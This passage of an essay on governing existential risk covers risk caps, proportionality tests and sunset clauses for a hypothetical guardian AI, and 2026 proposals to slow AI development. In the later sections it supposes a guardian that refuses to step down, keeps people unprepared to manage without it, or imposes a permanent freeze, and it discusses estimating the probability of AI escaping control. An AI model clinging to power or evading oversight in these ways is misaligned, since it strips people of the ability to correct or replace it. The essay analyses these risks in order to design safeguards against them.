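The closest thing to measured evidence on overprotection comes from research on children. In *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015) report that 86 per cent of English children aged 7 to 11 were allowed to travel to school without an adult in 1971, but only 25 per cent were in 2010. Their systematic review covered 21 papers that compared riskier outdoor play, such as climbing or playing unsupervised, with less risky play. It found that riskier play had positive effects overall, most often on physical activity. They also cite an experiment in which 14 weeks of risky play improved children's risk detection and self-esteem compared with a control group.

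*Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies (48 quantitative, 19 qualitative and 7 mixed). Risky play in general, and places that encourage it, were associated with better physical, mental and social health. Rough-and-tumble play was associated with more aggression, a link the 2015 review had not found. Ramsden and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

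They give no overall effect size, because the studies differed too much to combine in a meta-analysis. Instead they counted the statistically significant results in each direction, which gives a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one and so cannot show how much risky play helps. Some of the links may also exist because healthy and confident children seek out riskier games. The *2025 Position statement on active outdoor play* (2025) goes further and cites "emerging evidence" that very safe play spaces and intensive parenting may have contributed to anxiety among young people.

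The evidence that extra protection prevents injuries is mixed too. Brussoni and colleagues report that the rate at which Canadian children went to hospital with playground injuries fell from 45.8 to 32.7 per 100,000 between 1994/95 and 2011/12. But this may be because children used playgrounds less, and there was no clear fall in the United States or Britain, which took similar precautions.

Very little of this applies to civilisations. A child who breaks an arm usually recovers and can use the lesson as an adult, but humanity could not recover from extinction. It would also never need the lesson under a permanent guardian, because it would never have to manage danger alone. The comparison with childhood is slightly stronger for a temporary guardian such as Goertzel's Nanny, because people would eventually have to manage dangerous technology without it and would have had no practice.

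The play researchers also distinguish a risk, which a child can see and assess, from a hazard, which the child cannot. Head entrapment and strangulation were once the main causes of children's deaths on playgrounds, and both are now extremely rare. Brussoni and colleagues favour safety standards that remove such hazards but object to ones that make playgrounds dull. An engineered virus is more like a hazard than a risk in this sense, because most people would never see it coming.

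### Who praises struggle

Danger is easier to praise from a position of safety, and James, who called himself "a professor drawing a full salary", could long for it at Chautauqua without facing much of it himself. In a footnote quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and insists on preserving the ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including human predators. A guardian that kept people in danger for the good of their characters would behave much like those visitors.

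Testimony in favour of struggle is also biased, because the people it destroys rarely get to describe it. Suppose an ordeal kills 30 people out of 100, leaves 40 worse off and makes 30 stronger. If most of the memoirs come from the people it made stronger, readers will conclude that ordeals build character.

This doesn't refute the case for struggle, since some people who know exactly what danger can do still choose it, including mountaineers who have lost friends. But their example only supports letting people risk their own lives, not imposing risks on anyone else. James himself thought it unjust that accidents of birth gave some people nothing but toil and pain while others never experienced any. A guardian that withheld a cure so that patients could show courage would make that injustice worse.

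## Who decides how much existential risk to tolerate

A climber who goes without a rope risks only her own life, but a guardian AI's mandate has to set one acceptable level of extinction risk for everybody. That level can determine which policies are allowed. In the earlier three-policy example, lowering the cap from 5 per cent to 1 per cent ruled out licensed development and left only the freeze.

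### Why no calculation supplies the figure

The cap on existential risk cannot be zero, because every policy carries some risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits Earth about once every 100 million years, and thinks such an impact could well wipe out humans. A guardian could perhaps deflect the asteroid, but that would bring the risk of misuse that Deudney described.

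Better estimates of risk would not settle the figure either. Suppose a technology adds a probability *r* of extinction but makes the future better by a fraction *g* if nothing goes wrong. It raises the expected value of the future if (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, which means

*r* < *g* / (1 + *g*)

Under the formula, someone who thinks the technology would make the future 1 per cent better should accept a risk of up to about 1 per cent, while someone who thinks it would make the future twice as good should accept up to 50 per cent. The two could differ this much and still agree on every fact about how the technology works. A third person might reject the formula because she thinks nobody may gamble with everyone's lives. Scientists can estimate *r*, but how good a future is and whether to gamble on it are questions of value.

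### Ways of setting a limit

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk is acceptable from how people behave. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), he assumed that society had found, through trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in dollars, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones.

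In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that people accept the balance society has reached between risks and benefits. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, so they evidently did not accept that balance. People may live with a risk because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it. Starr's method is even less useful for extinction risk, since no society can find the right level by trial and error.

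Safety agencies set fixed limits on risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. If extinction were the only danger, the upper limit would allow about a 1 per cent chance of it per century.

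The HSE has a much stricter rule for accidents with many victims. It regards a risk of killing 50 or more people at once as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Applying the same average to an event that would kill all eight billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. Kent makes a similar calculation from British rules on radioactive waste, which limit the yearly risk of killing about five people to one in a million. He then also counts the 10¹⁷ future lives he thinks Earth could support.

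| Rule, applied to extinction | Highest yearly risk | Compared with the asteroid risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times higher |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 100 times higher |
| HSE rule for 50 deaths, scaled up | 1 in 800 billion | 8,000 times lower |
| Kent, people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 million times lower |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 100 trillion times lower |

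The lowest limits make no sense as a cap on total risk, because the risk from asteroids alone would exceed them. Kent meant his for single, avoidable hazards such as a physics experiment. When critics told him that such limits would make progress impossible, he answered that nobody had yet shown this, and that physicists might have to delay or give up some experiments. That answer is reasonable for a particle collider, but a guardian that applied the same limit to every invention would probably approve almost none, since nobody can demonstrate safety to one part in 10¹⁵ for anything truly new.

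In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use cost–benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do. The United States already spends roughly $10 million to save a life. At that rate, cutting extinction risk by one in 1,000 is worth $3.3 trillion to 330 million Americans, even if future generations are ignored. Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to demand the much larger sacrifices that concern for the far future could justify, because citizens would not accept them.

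The method works less well as a rule for a guardian. The $10 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves in a world that carries on without them. A worker who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk for an extra $1,000 would not sell her life for $10 million, let alone everyone else's. Future people cannot pay anything, but a guardian that leaves them out ignores most of what extinction would destroy. If it instead prices Kent's 10¹⁷ lives at $10 million each, avoiding a one-in-ten-billion risk of extinction is worth about a year of world output.

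In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to danger. An absolute right would forbid driving, so he allows exposure when it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, other people's cars endanger me, but I may drive too. This test would rule out letting a company's owners keep the profits of a technology that could kill everyone. Like the narrow person-affecting view, the test gives little guidance about people whose existence depends on the decision.

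### The atmospheric ignition case

A few physicists working on the atomic bomb had to judge a risk to all life on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided only further experiments could confirm that this would not happen. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they meanwhile kept working on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first.

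Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, checked the physics and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a 1946 report, after the first bomb had exploded, and found that the losses were always greater. Nobody had measured the fusion rate, so they had to estimate it from theory. Measurements in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than they had assumed.

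The well-known "three in a million" figure first appeared in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton, and does not come from any of this work. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, according to which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were above "approximately three in one million", but calculation put it slightly lower. Kent could find no way to derive such a number from the 1946 report. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe later said that Compton never saw his calculations.

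Kent doubts that it was a misunderstanding, because as far as he knows Compton never corrected the article. He infers that Compton did think three in a million was about the most the Allies should risk. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising powerful AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000.

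There is good evidence that the physicists took the danger seriously and found a sound argument against it, but no good evidence that they set a limit on acceptable risk before the test and compared a calculated risk with it. Another of Compton's decisions is better documented. In 1942 he let Enrico Fermi start the first nuclear reactor in the middle of Chicago without telling the university's president. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his explanation that the president, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no. The makers of a guardian AI might avoid asking the public for the same reason.

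Any calculated risk also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), express the full probability of a catastrophe *X* as

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

where *A* means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 per cent. The full risk is about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Such flaws do occur. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers expected, because they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium. A guardian's cap of one in a billion would mean very little unless the guardian's reasoning were almost that reliable.

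### Candidates for the decision

Experts are the obvious people to estimate a risk, but they disagree about the risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Experts also have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kent objects that laboratories choose the scientists who judge their experiments, and that those scientists then apply their own standards of acceptable risk.

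Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar complaint about the study of existential risk. They argue that its leading definitions depend on values few people share, such as the belief that the future matters mainly for the enormous number of posthuman lives it could contain. They doubt many people would class permanent stagnation with extinction, as Bostrom does. Cremer and Kemp would study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and let far more people decide which risks are worth taking.

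They also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat with emergency powers that outlast it and may not help. One study they cite found that natural disasters killed more people where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for their severity. A guardian AI would hold greater emergency powers than any government has had.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they argue that nobody knows which view is, so it is dangerous to rely on one favoured by a small and powerful group. Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on unusual values. Cremer and Kemp largely agree about extinction, and their criticism applies mainly to other supposed catastrophes, such as stagnation. This makes a mandate difficult to write, because preventing extinction, the one goal that nearly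 everyone shares, also permits a freeze.

States could decide, but any one of them can endanger all the others. If ten states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging an experiment safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Requiring all ten to agree would prevent most of these mistakes but give every government a veto.

A global vote would be fairer to the people alive now. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a cure for ageing, and 40 per cent would accept none. If the majority wins, 3.2 billion people face a risk they rejected. If the minority can block the cure, many of the other 4.8 billion may die for lack of it. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect cautious people, but Hanson's objection to the long reflection would then apply, because just over a third of voters could prolong an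 existing freeze for ever.

People cannot each choose their own level of existential risk, as climbers can choose theirs. The most reckless person would decide for everyone if anyone could go ahead with a risky project, and the most timid person would decide if anyone could veto it. A guardian could still make a common limit easier to bear by offering people who wanted more risk whatever benefits it could provide safely, such as medicines it had developed itself. It would have to compensate in advance those who wanted less risk, since nobody can compensate them after an extinction.

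None of these procedures includes future people. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and a world vote could reserve seats for similar trustees. But the trustees would have to weigh the danger that future people never exist against the danger that they live in permanent stagnation, without being able to ask them which is worse.

The guardian might do better by estimating what people would want if they were well informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposed something like this for AI in general. A guardian could predict how much risk each person would accept after learning the facts and thinking them over, and might make a reasonable guess about their descendants. But people's considered views could still differ as widely as their present ones, so it would also need a voting rule. People also could not check the result, so if most of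 them objected to a ban, the guardian could answer that their wiser selves approved of it. It would be safer for the guardian to publish its estimate as advice and let people vote on the limit.

### Limits for AI today

AI developers already decide how much danger to accept from their own products, usually without stating a probability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the risk OpenAI accepts depends partly on what its rivals do.

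Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to write down in advance how they will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must define tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and allow a margin for error. They must also reduce any risk they judge unacceptable before they go ahead. The code covers dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, which is much the same arrangement that Kent criticised in physics.

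In "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies set explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to work out which AI capabilities are too dangerous. They would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on capabilities, because estimates of risk are too unreliable.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes estimating a "Compton constant", *p*, the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. If such a risk arises once in every period *τ*, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is

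*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

If each launch has a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of ending human control and there is one launch a year, people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control for a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a thousand years. A cap on the risk of each launch therefore does little in the long run unless it tightens over time or the number of launches is also limited.

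### What the public would accept

Surveys suggest that many people want much less risk than experts think they face. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel says expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent.

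The same survey illustrates how much the wording matters. Ninety-four per cent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which carries about a one in 30 million chance of death per flight. Yet if half of them would refuse a 1 per cent risk for large benefits, the other half would accept it or were unsure, even though it is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. People may demand a very high standard when asked only about safety, and relax it when also asked about the benefits. A mandate based on answers about safety alone would be far stricter than one based on answers that also took the benefits into account.

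We also can't infer consent from how people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone who expects AI to end the world, and sees no candidate who could prevent it, may sensibly vote on the price of food, though by Starr's method that vote might look like acceptance of an enormous risk.

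## Proportionality, least restrictive means and expiry dates

Even if everyone agreed on a risk cap, a guardian AI would still have to choose among the policies that met it. In the earlier three-policy example, a cap of 5 per cent permitted both licensed development and a permanent freeze. Courts make a similar choice when a government restricts rights in order to protect the public, and many use a test called proportionality.

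### The proportionality test

A restriction has to pass four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: it serves a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Suitability: it actually helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the purpose equally well.
4. Balance: the good it does outweighs the harm.

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its version of the proportionality test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil and about $600 in cash. Canadian law treated anyone who possessed a narcotic as a trafficker unless they could prove otherwise, which conflicted with the presumption of innocence. The court agreed that fighting the drug trade was an important aim, but the rule failed on suitability, because having a small amount of a drug is poor evidence that someone intends to sell it. The court also held that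 a government must justify any limit it places on a right.

The necessity step rules out a measure only if a milder one would work just as well, which makes it weaker than it looks. Aharon Barak, then president of Israel's Supreme Court, faced this problem in a 2004 case about the separation barrier near Jerusalem. The army's route would have cut villagers off from their farmland. Another route would have harmed them much less, but the army considered it slightly less secure, so the army's route passed the necessity step. The court rejected most of that route at the last step because the small gain in security did not justify so much extra harm. In his book *Proportionality* (2012), Barak argues that judges should compare a measure's extra benefit with its extra harm in this way.

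A guardian AI would constantly meet the same problem. The necessity test rejects a policy only if a milder one would be equally effective. A ban on all biology will nearly always be a little safer than a licensing system, so the ban passes. A risk cap corrects this by requiring a milder policy only to keep risk under the cap, even if a stricter policy would be safer.

### Public health and the Siracusa Principles

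Public health officials follow a similar rule when they deal with infectious disease. In "Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain" (2002), James Childress and colleagues require an intervention to infringe people's liberty and privacy as little as possible. If a patient with tuberculosis keeps missing doses and could infect other people, officials should try sending a health worker to watch the patient take the drugs before resorting to detention.

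The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), a guide to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, apply the idea to human rights law. The treaty lets states limit some rights for reasons such as public health and safety. Under the Principles, a limit must respond to a pressing need, and a state may use "no more restrictive means than are required". The state bears the burden of justifying the limit, and people must be able to challenge its abuse.

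Stricter rules apply when a state suspends rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Each measure must address an actual or imminent danger, and "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. The legislature must review the measures periodically, and the state must end them as soon as it can and then restore all rights in full.

A guardian that followed these emergency rules could do very little about dangers that had not yet appeared, and an engineered virus might spread around the world before anyone recognised the threat as imminent. The rules on ordinary limits suit a guardian better because they allow preventive measures such as laboratory licences.

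### A rule for choosing policies

The necessity test can be stated as a rule for a guardian. Let *P*(*x*) be the extinction risk under policy *x*, *B*(*x*) the amount that the policy restricts people, and *c* the risk cap. The guardian should choose the policy with the

lowest *B*(*x*) for which *P*(*x*) ≤ *c*

Suppose that a new laboratory technique could make a virus deadly enough to kill everyone, and that the cap for this danger is 0.1 per cent per century. The guardian has three policies to choose from (the numbers are invented):

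| Policy | Risk per century | Biology prevented | People under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every laboratory | 0.08% | None | 2 million biologists |
| License the technique | 0.09% | 2% | 5,000 licence holders |
| Ban biology | 0.01% | All of it | Anyone who might hide a laboratory |

All three policies meet the cap. The ban is the safest but prevents the most research and needs the most surveillance, so the guardian must reject it. If the cap were 0.05 per cent, only the ban would qualify, and the guardian should then look for milder policies not on the list, such as licensing combined with monitoring, before accepting the ban.

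Choosing between monitoring and licensing requires a measure of restriction that can compare lost privacy with lost research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, offers a rough one in *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007). Its "intervention ladder" runs from doing nothing, through information and incentives, to removing choice, and each higher rung needs a stronger justification. The ladder ranks policies by how coercive they are but does not measure how much people lose, so a ban on one obscure method and a ban on all medicine would both be on the top rung. A guardian's measure would also have to count duration, since a permanent ban takes far more from people than a one-year ban.

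The guardian would need to apply the rule to all its policies together. If biology used up 0.09 percentage points of a total cap of 0.1, only 0.01 would be left for nuclear power and AI, and the guardian might have to ban those instead.

Somebody must also bear the burden of proof. The strong precautionary principle places it on the inventor, while the Siracusa Principles place it on whoever imposes the restriction. A mandate could divide it by requiring inventors to disclose what their technique does and test it as far as they safely can, and requiring the guardian to show that no milder control would keep the risk below the cap. If neither could prove its case, the guardian could impose a short ban while people gathered evidence.

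The burden of proof has little effect unless a reviewer can reject the guardian's answer. The Siracusa Principles deny national authorities the final word on whether their own emergency measures are necessary. But human reviewers would struggle to check the reasoning of a machine much cleverer than they are. Some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish, because a full explanation of why a technique could kill everyone might serve as instructions. Courts sometimes hear secret evidence in closed sessions, and a small panel could do the same, though it would still rely on the guardian to explain what the evidence meant.

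A review panel that can lift bans could also cause the disaster the guardian exists to prevent. One compromise would let the panel replace a ban only with another policy whose risk, by an independent estimate, was within the cap.

### When the feared loss is extinction

The balancing step may not limit a guardian at all if the harm the guardian is trying to prevent is large enough. On Bostrom's lower bound of 10³² possible human lives, cutting extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ saves a trillion lives on average, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Hardly anything a guardian could do to eight billion people would outweigh that, so even searching every home daily or torturing a suspect on a very faint suspicion would pass.

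Part of this problem comes from counting future lives when weighing a measure's benefits but not when weighing its harms. If extinction is so bad because it would prevent 10³² lives, then a permanent ban on leaving Earth is nearly as bad for the same reason, and it badly fails the proportionality test. But counting future lives on both sides does not help against brutal, brief measures, because a year of torture chambers might have no effect on how many people eventually live in space.

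The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offers a way of balancing that keeps the numbers small. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985), he argues that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He later turned this into a formula. The weight of the reason for a restriction, relative to the right it limits, is

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

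where the upper line concerns the reason and the lower line the right. *I* is how serious the harm would be, *A* is how important the principle is in general, and *R* is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores a light harm as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence ½, and a claim that is merely not evidently false ¼.

Suppose a guardian wants to ban biology because of a danger that is merely not evidently false. Extinction and the loss of biology are both serious harms, each scored 4, but the loss of biology is certain. If the two principles are equally important in general, *W* is (4 × ¼) / (4 × 1), or ¼, and the ban fails. This works because no harm can score more than 4, but the cap also has the odd effect that extinction scores no higher than any other serious harm. Raising its score to reflect eight billion deaths would bring the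 original problem back.

Alexy's *R* discounts speculative harms, which is sensible when weak evidence usually means that a danger isn't real. But there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from, so every warning of it is speculative to some degree. A guardian should at least distinguish a danger with a known mechanism that scientists can investigate, as they did with atmospheric ignition, from one that somebody has merely imagined.

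Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed that people should treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. But small risks add up. If a guardian ignored a thousand separate techniques that each carried a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction, the total risk would be almost 5 per cent. Such a threshold is therefore safe only if it applies to the total risk, in which case it works much like a risk cap.

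No rule of this kind avoids every problem. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may favor giving up a certain good for a minuscule chance of something enormous, favor passing up enormous gains to avoid a minuscule increase in risk, or rank *A* above *B* and *B* above *C* without ranking *A* above *C*.

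Some writers would forbid certain means no matter how many lives they could save. The Siracusa Principles list rights that no state may suspend even to save the life of the nation, including freedom of thought and freedom from torture, slavery and medical experiments without consent. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects in a plan to save others. A guardian bound by such limits might have to let everyone die rather than torture one person. Many people would reject that result, but such a case is probably much rarer than one in which a powerful guardian wrongly believes that torture is necessary.

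These absolute limits would not prevent stagnation. A guardian could close every laboratory and ground every spacecraft without torturing or enslaving anyone. To prevent permanent stagnation, the mandate would need to limit how long restrictions can last.

### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The best-known early example is the Roman dictatorship. A consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a particular emergency, usually a war, for no more than six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an enemy army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks. The time limit held for roughly three centuries. Then Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, became dictator in 82 BC with no fixed term. He eventually resigned, but nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC.

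Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, defends modern sunset clauses in "Temporary Legislation" (2007). Legislators often know least about a new danger when they first respond to it, and may overreact after a disaster. A temporary law lets them act, learn from the results and decide again. It also ends unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it, so its opponents don't need a majority to repeal it.

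In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. After a terrorist attack, the government could use them on its own for a week or two. It would then need a simple majority in the legislature to keep them for about two months, 60 per cent for the next two, 70 per cent for the following two, and 80 per cent from then on. After about half a year, just over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency by voting against renewal.

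Ackerman's rising majorities suit a danger that fades, as the fear of another attack often does. They are much less suitable for a method of making a deadly virus, which stays dangerous once people know about it. A guardian's mandate could require rising majorities for exceptional measures, such as closing borders, and an ordinary majority for lasting controls, such as laboratory licences.

Expiry dates often fail to end emergency powers. By early 2019, American presidents had declared 58 emergencies under a 1976 law that makes each one lapse after a year unless the president renews it, and 31 were still in force. Other well-known powers also outlasted their first term:

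| Power | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British anti-terrorism act, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year | Presidents have renewed it every year since, more than 40 times |
| 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act, 2001 | About four years | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
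| French state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days | Parliament extended it six times, to almost two years, then moved several powers into ordinary law |

These cases are famous partly because the powers lasted so long, so they make renewal look more common than it is. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had expired by March 2022. Still, the famous cases show that a legislature can renew a power many times, or make it permanent, without breaking the rule meant to limit it.

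### The last day of a 200-year term

Goertzel's AI Nanny has its own sunset clause, which requires it to cede control within 200 years to "a more intelligent AI" rather than to people. But its duty to block threatening technologies would also cover that AI. Unless it makes an exception and lets somebody build its successor, there may be nothing to hand control to when the term ends.

Suppose there is a successor, but the world is still so dangerous that extinction would be likely if the Nanny gave up control. A strict expiry date would require it to do so anyway. An automatic extension would keep people safe, but a world with dangerous technology might always look too dangerous, so the Nanny might never give up control. Goertzel suggests that people could relaunch the Nanny with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. This would be better than a date alone, provided that someone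 other than the Nanny judged whether the world had met the condition.

Regular renewal would still be much better than permanent power if people had a real chance of refusing. Suppose they vote on each new 200-year term and renew the guardian 90 per cent of the time. It would stay for 2,000 years on average and have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. If people renewed it 99 per cent of the time, the average would be 20,000 years and the chance of lasting 10,000 would be 61 per cent. Generations that had never lived without a guardian might renew it almost every time.

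No outside force could make the guardian respect a vote against it. The Roman time limit worked while dictators depended on other people's soldiers, but a guardian with its own robots would be closer to Sulla, whose army was loyal to him. The guardian's makers would have to build the duty to step down into its goals and rank it above protection, or the guardian could always find a reason to stay. If they specified this duty correctly the first time, the guardian would step down as reliably as it did everything else, which would be an advantage over human rulers.

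A guardian could also keep people unprepared for its departure. If its mandate rewards only safety, and people are safer under its protection, it gains from making them unable to manage without it. It might keep the workings of its surveillance secret or neglect to train inspectors. Even a guardian with no such motive could leave people out of practice at protecting themselves.

The mandate should therefore require the guardian to prepare people to take over, with independent tests of whether they are ready. The guardian could hand over less dangerous tasks first, such as controlling ordinary epidemics, and take them back if people failed. It couldn't safely test people on a virus that might kill everyone, so the final hand-over would always involve some risk, and a cap on risk that didn't allow for this would make the guardian permanent.

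### The 2026 calls to slow AI

Nobody is writing a mandate for a guardian AI yet, but in 2026 several people proposed ways to hold back AI development until it was safer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories argued that society "may need the option to buy time", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, and asked the US government to support work on the tools to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called the language "slightly vague". The statement did not need an end date because it only requested an option, but anyone who later used that option would need to set one.

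In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further and argued that companies must slow down. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Part of his argument concerns what lawyers would call suitability. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is an estimate of how much time would help, not an end date for the slowdown. He expects the oversight to last longer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his support for "permanent embedded evaluators", independent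 inspectors who work within the companies.

Amodei added more detail in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability levels without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei leaves those levels for an agency to set.

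Several features of the plan would help it pass a necessity test. It covers only the leading companies, and it exempts safety research from the wait. The condition for releasing blocked models is also the right kind, because it depends on safety rather than a date. But the plan gives no figures, so nobody can tell when a company has met that condition. A complete rule would specify what evidence justifies extending the wait and how often the agency may extend it.

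Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it lasts 14 days and could get longer. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, which is close to Gersen's case for acting temporarily and learning from the results.

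Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger measures. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. It would also ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this ban as permanent.

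| Measure | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | After 14 days, though the period may grow |
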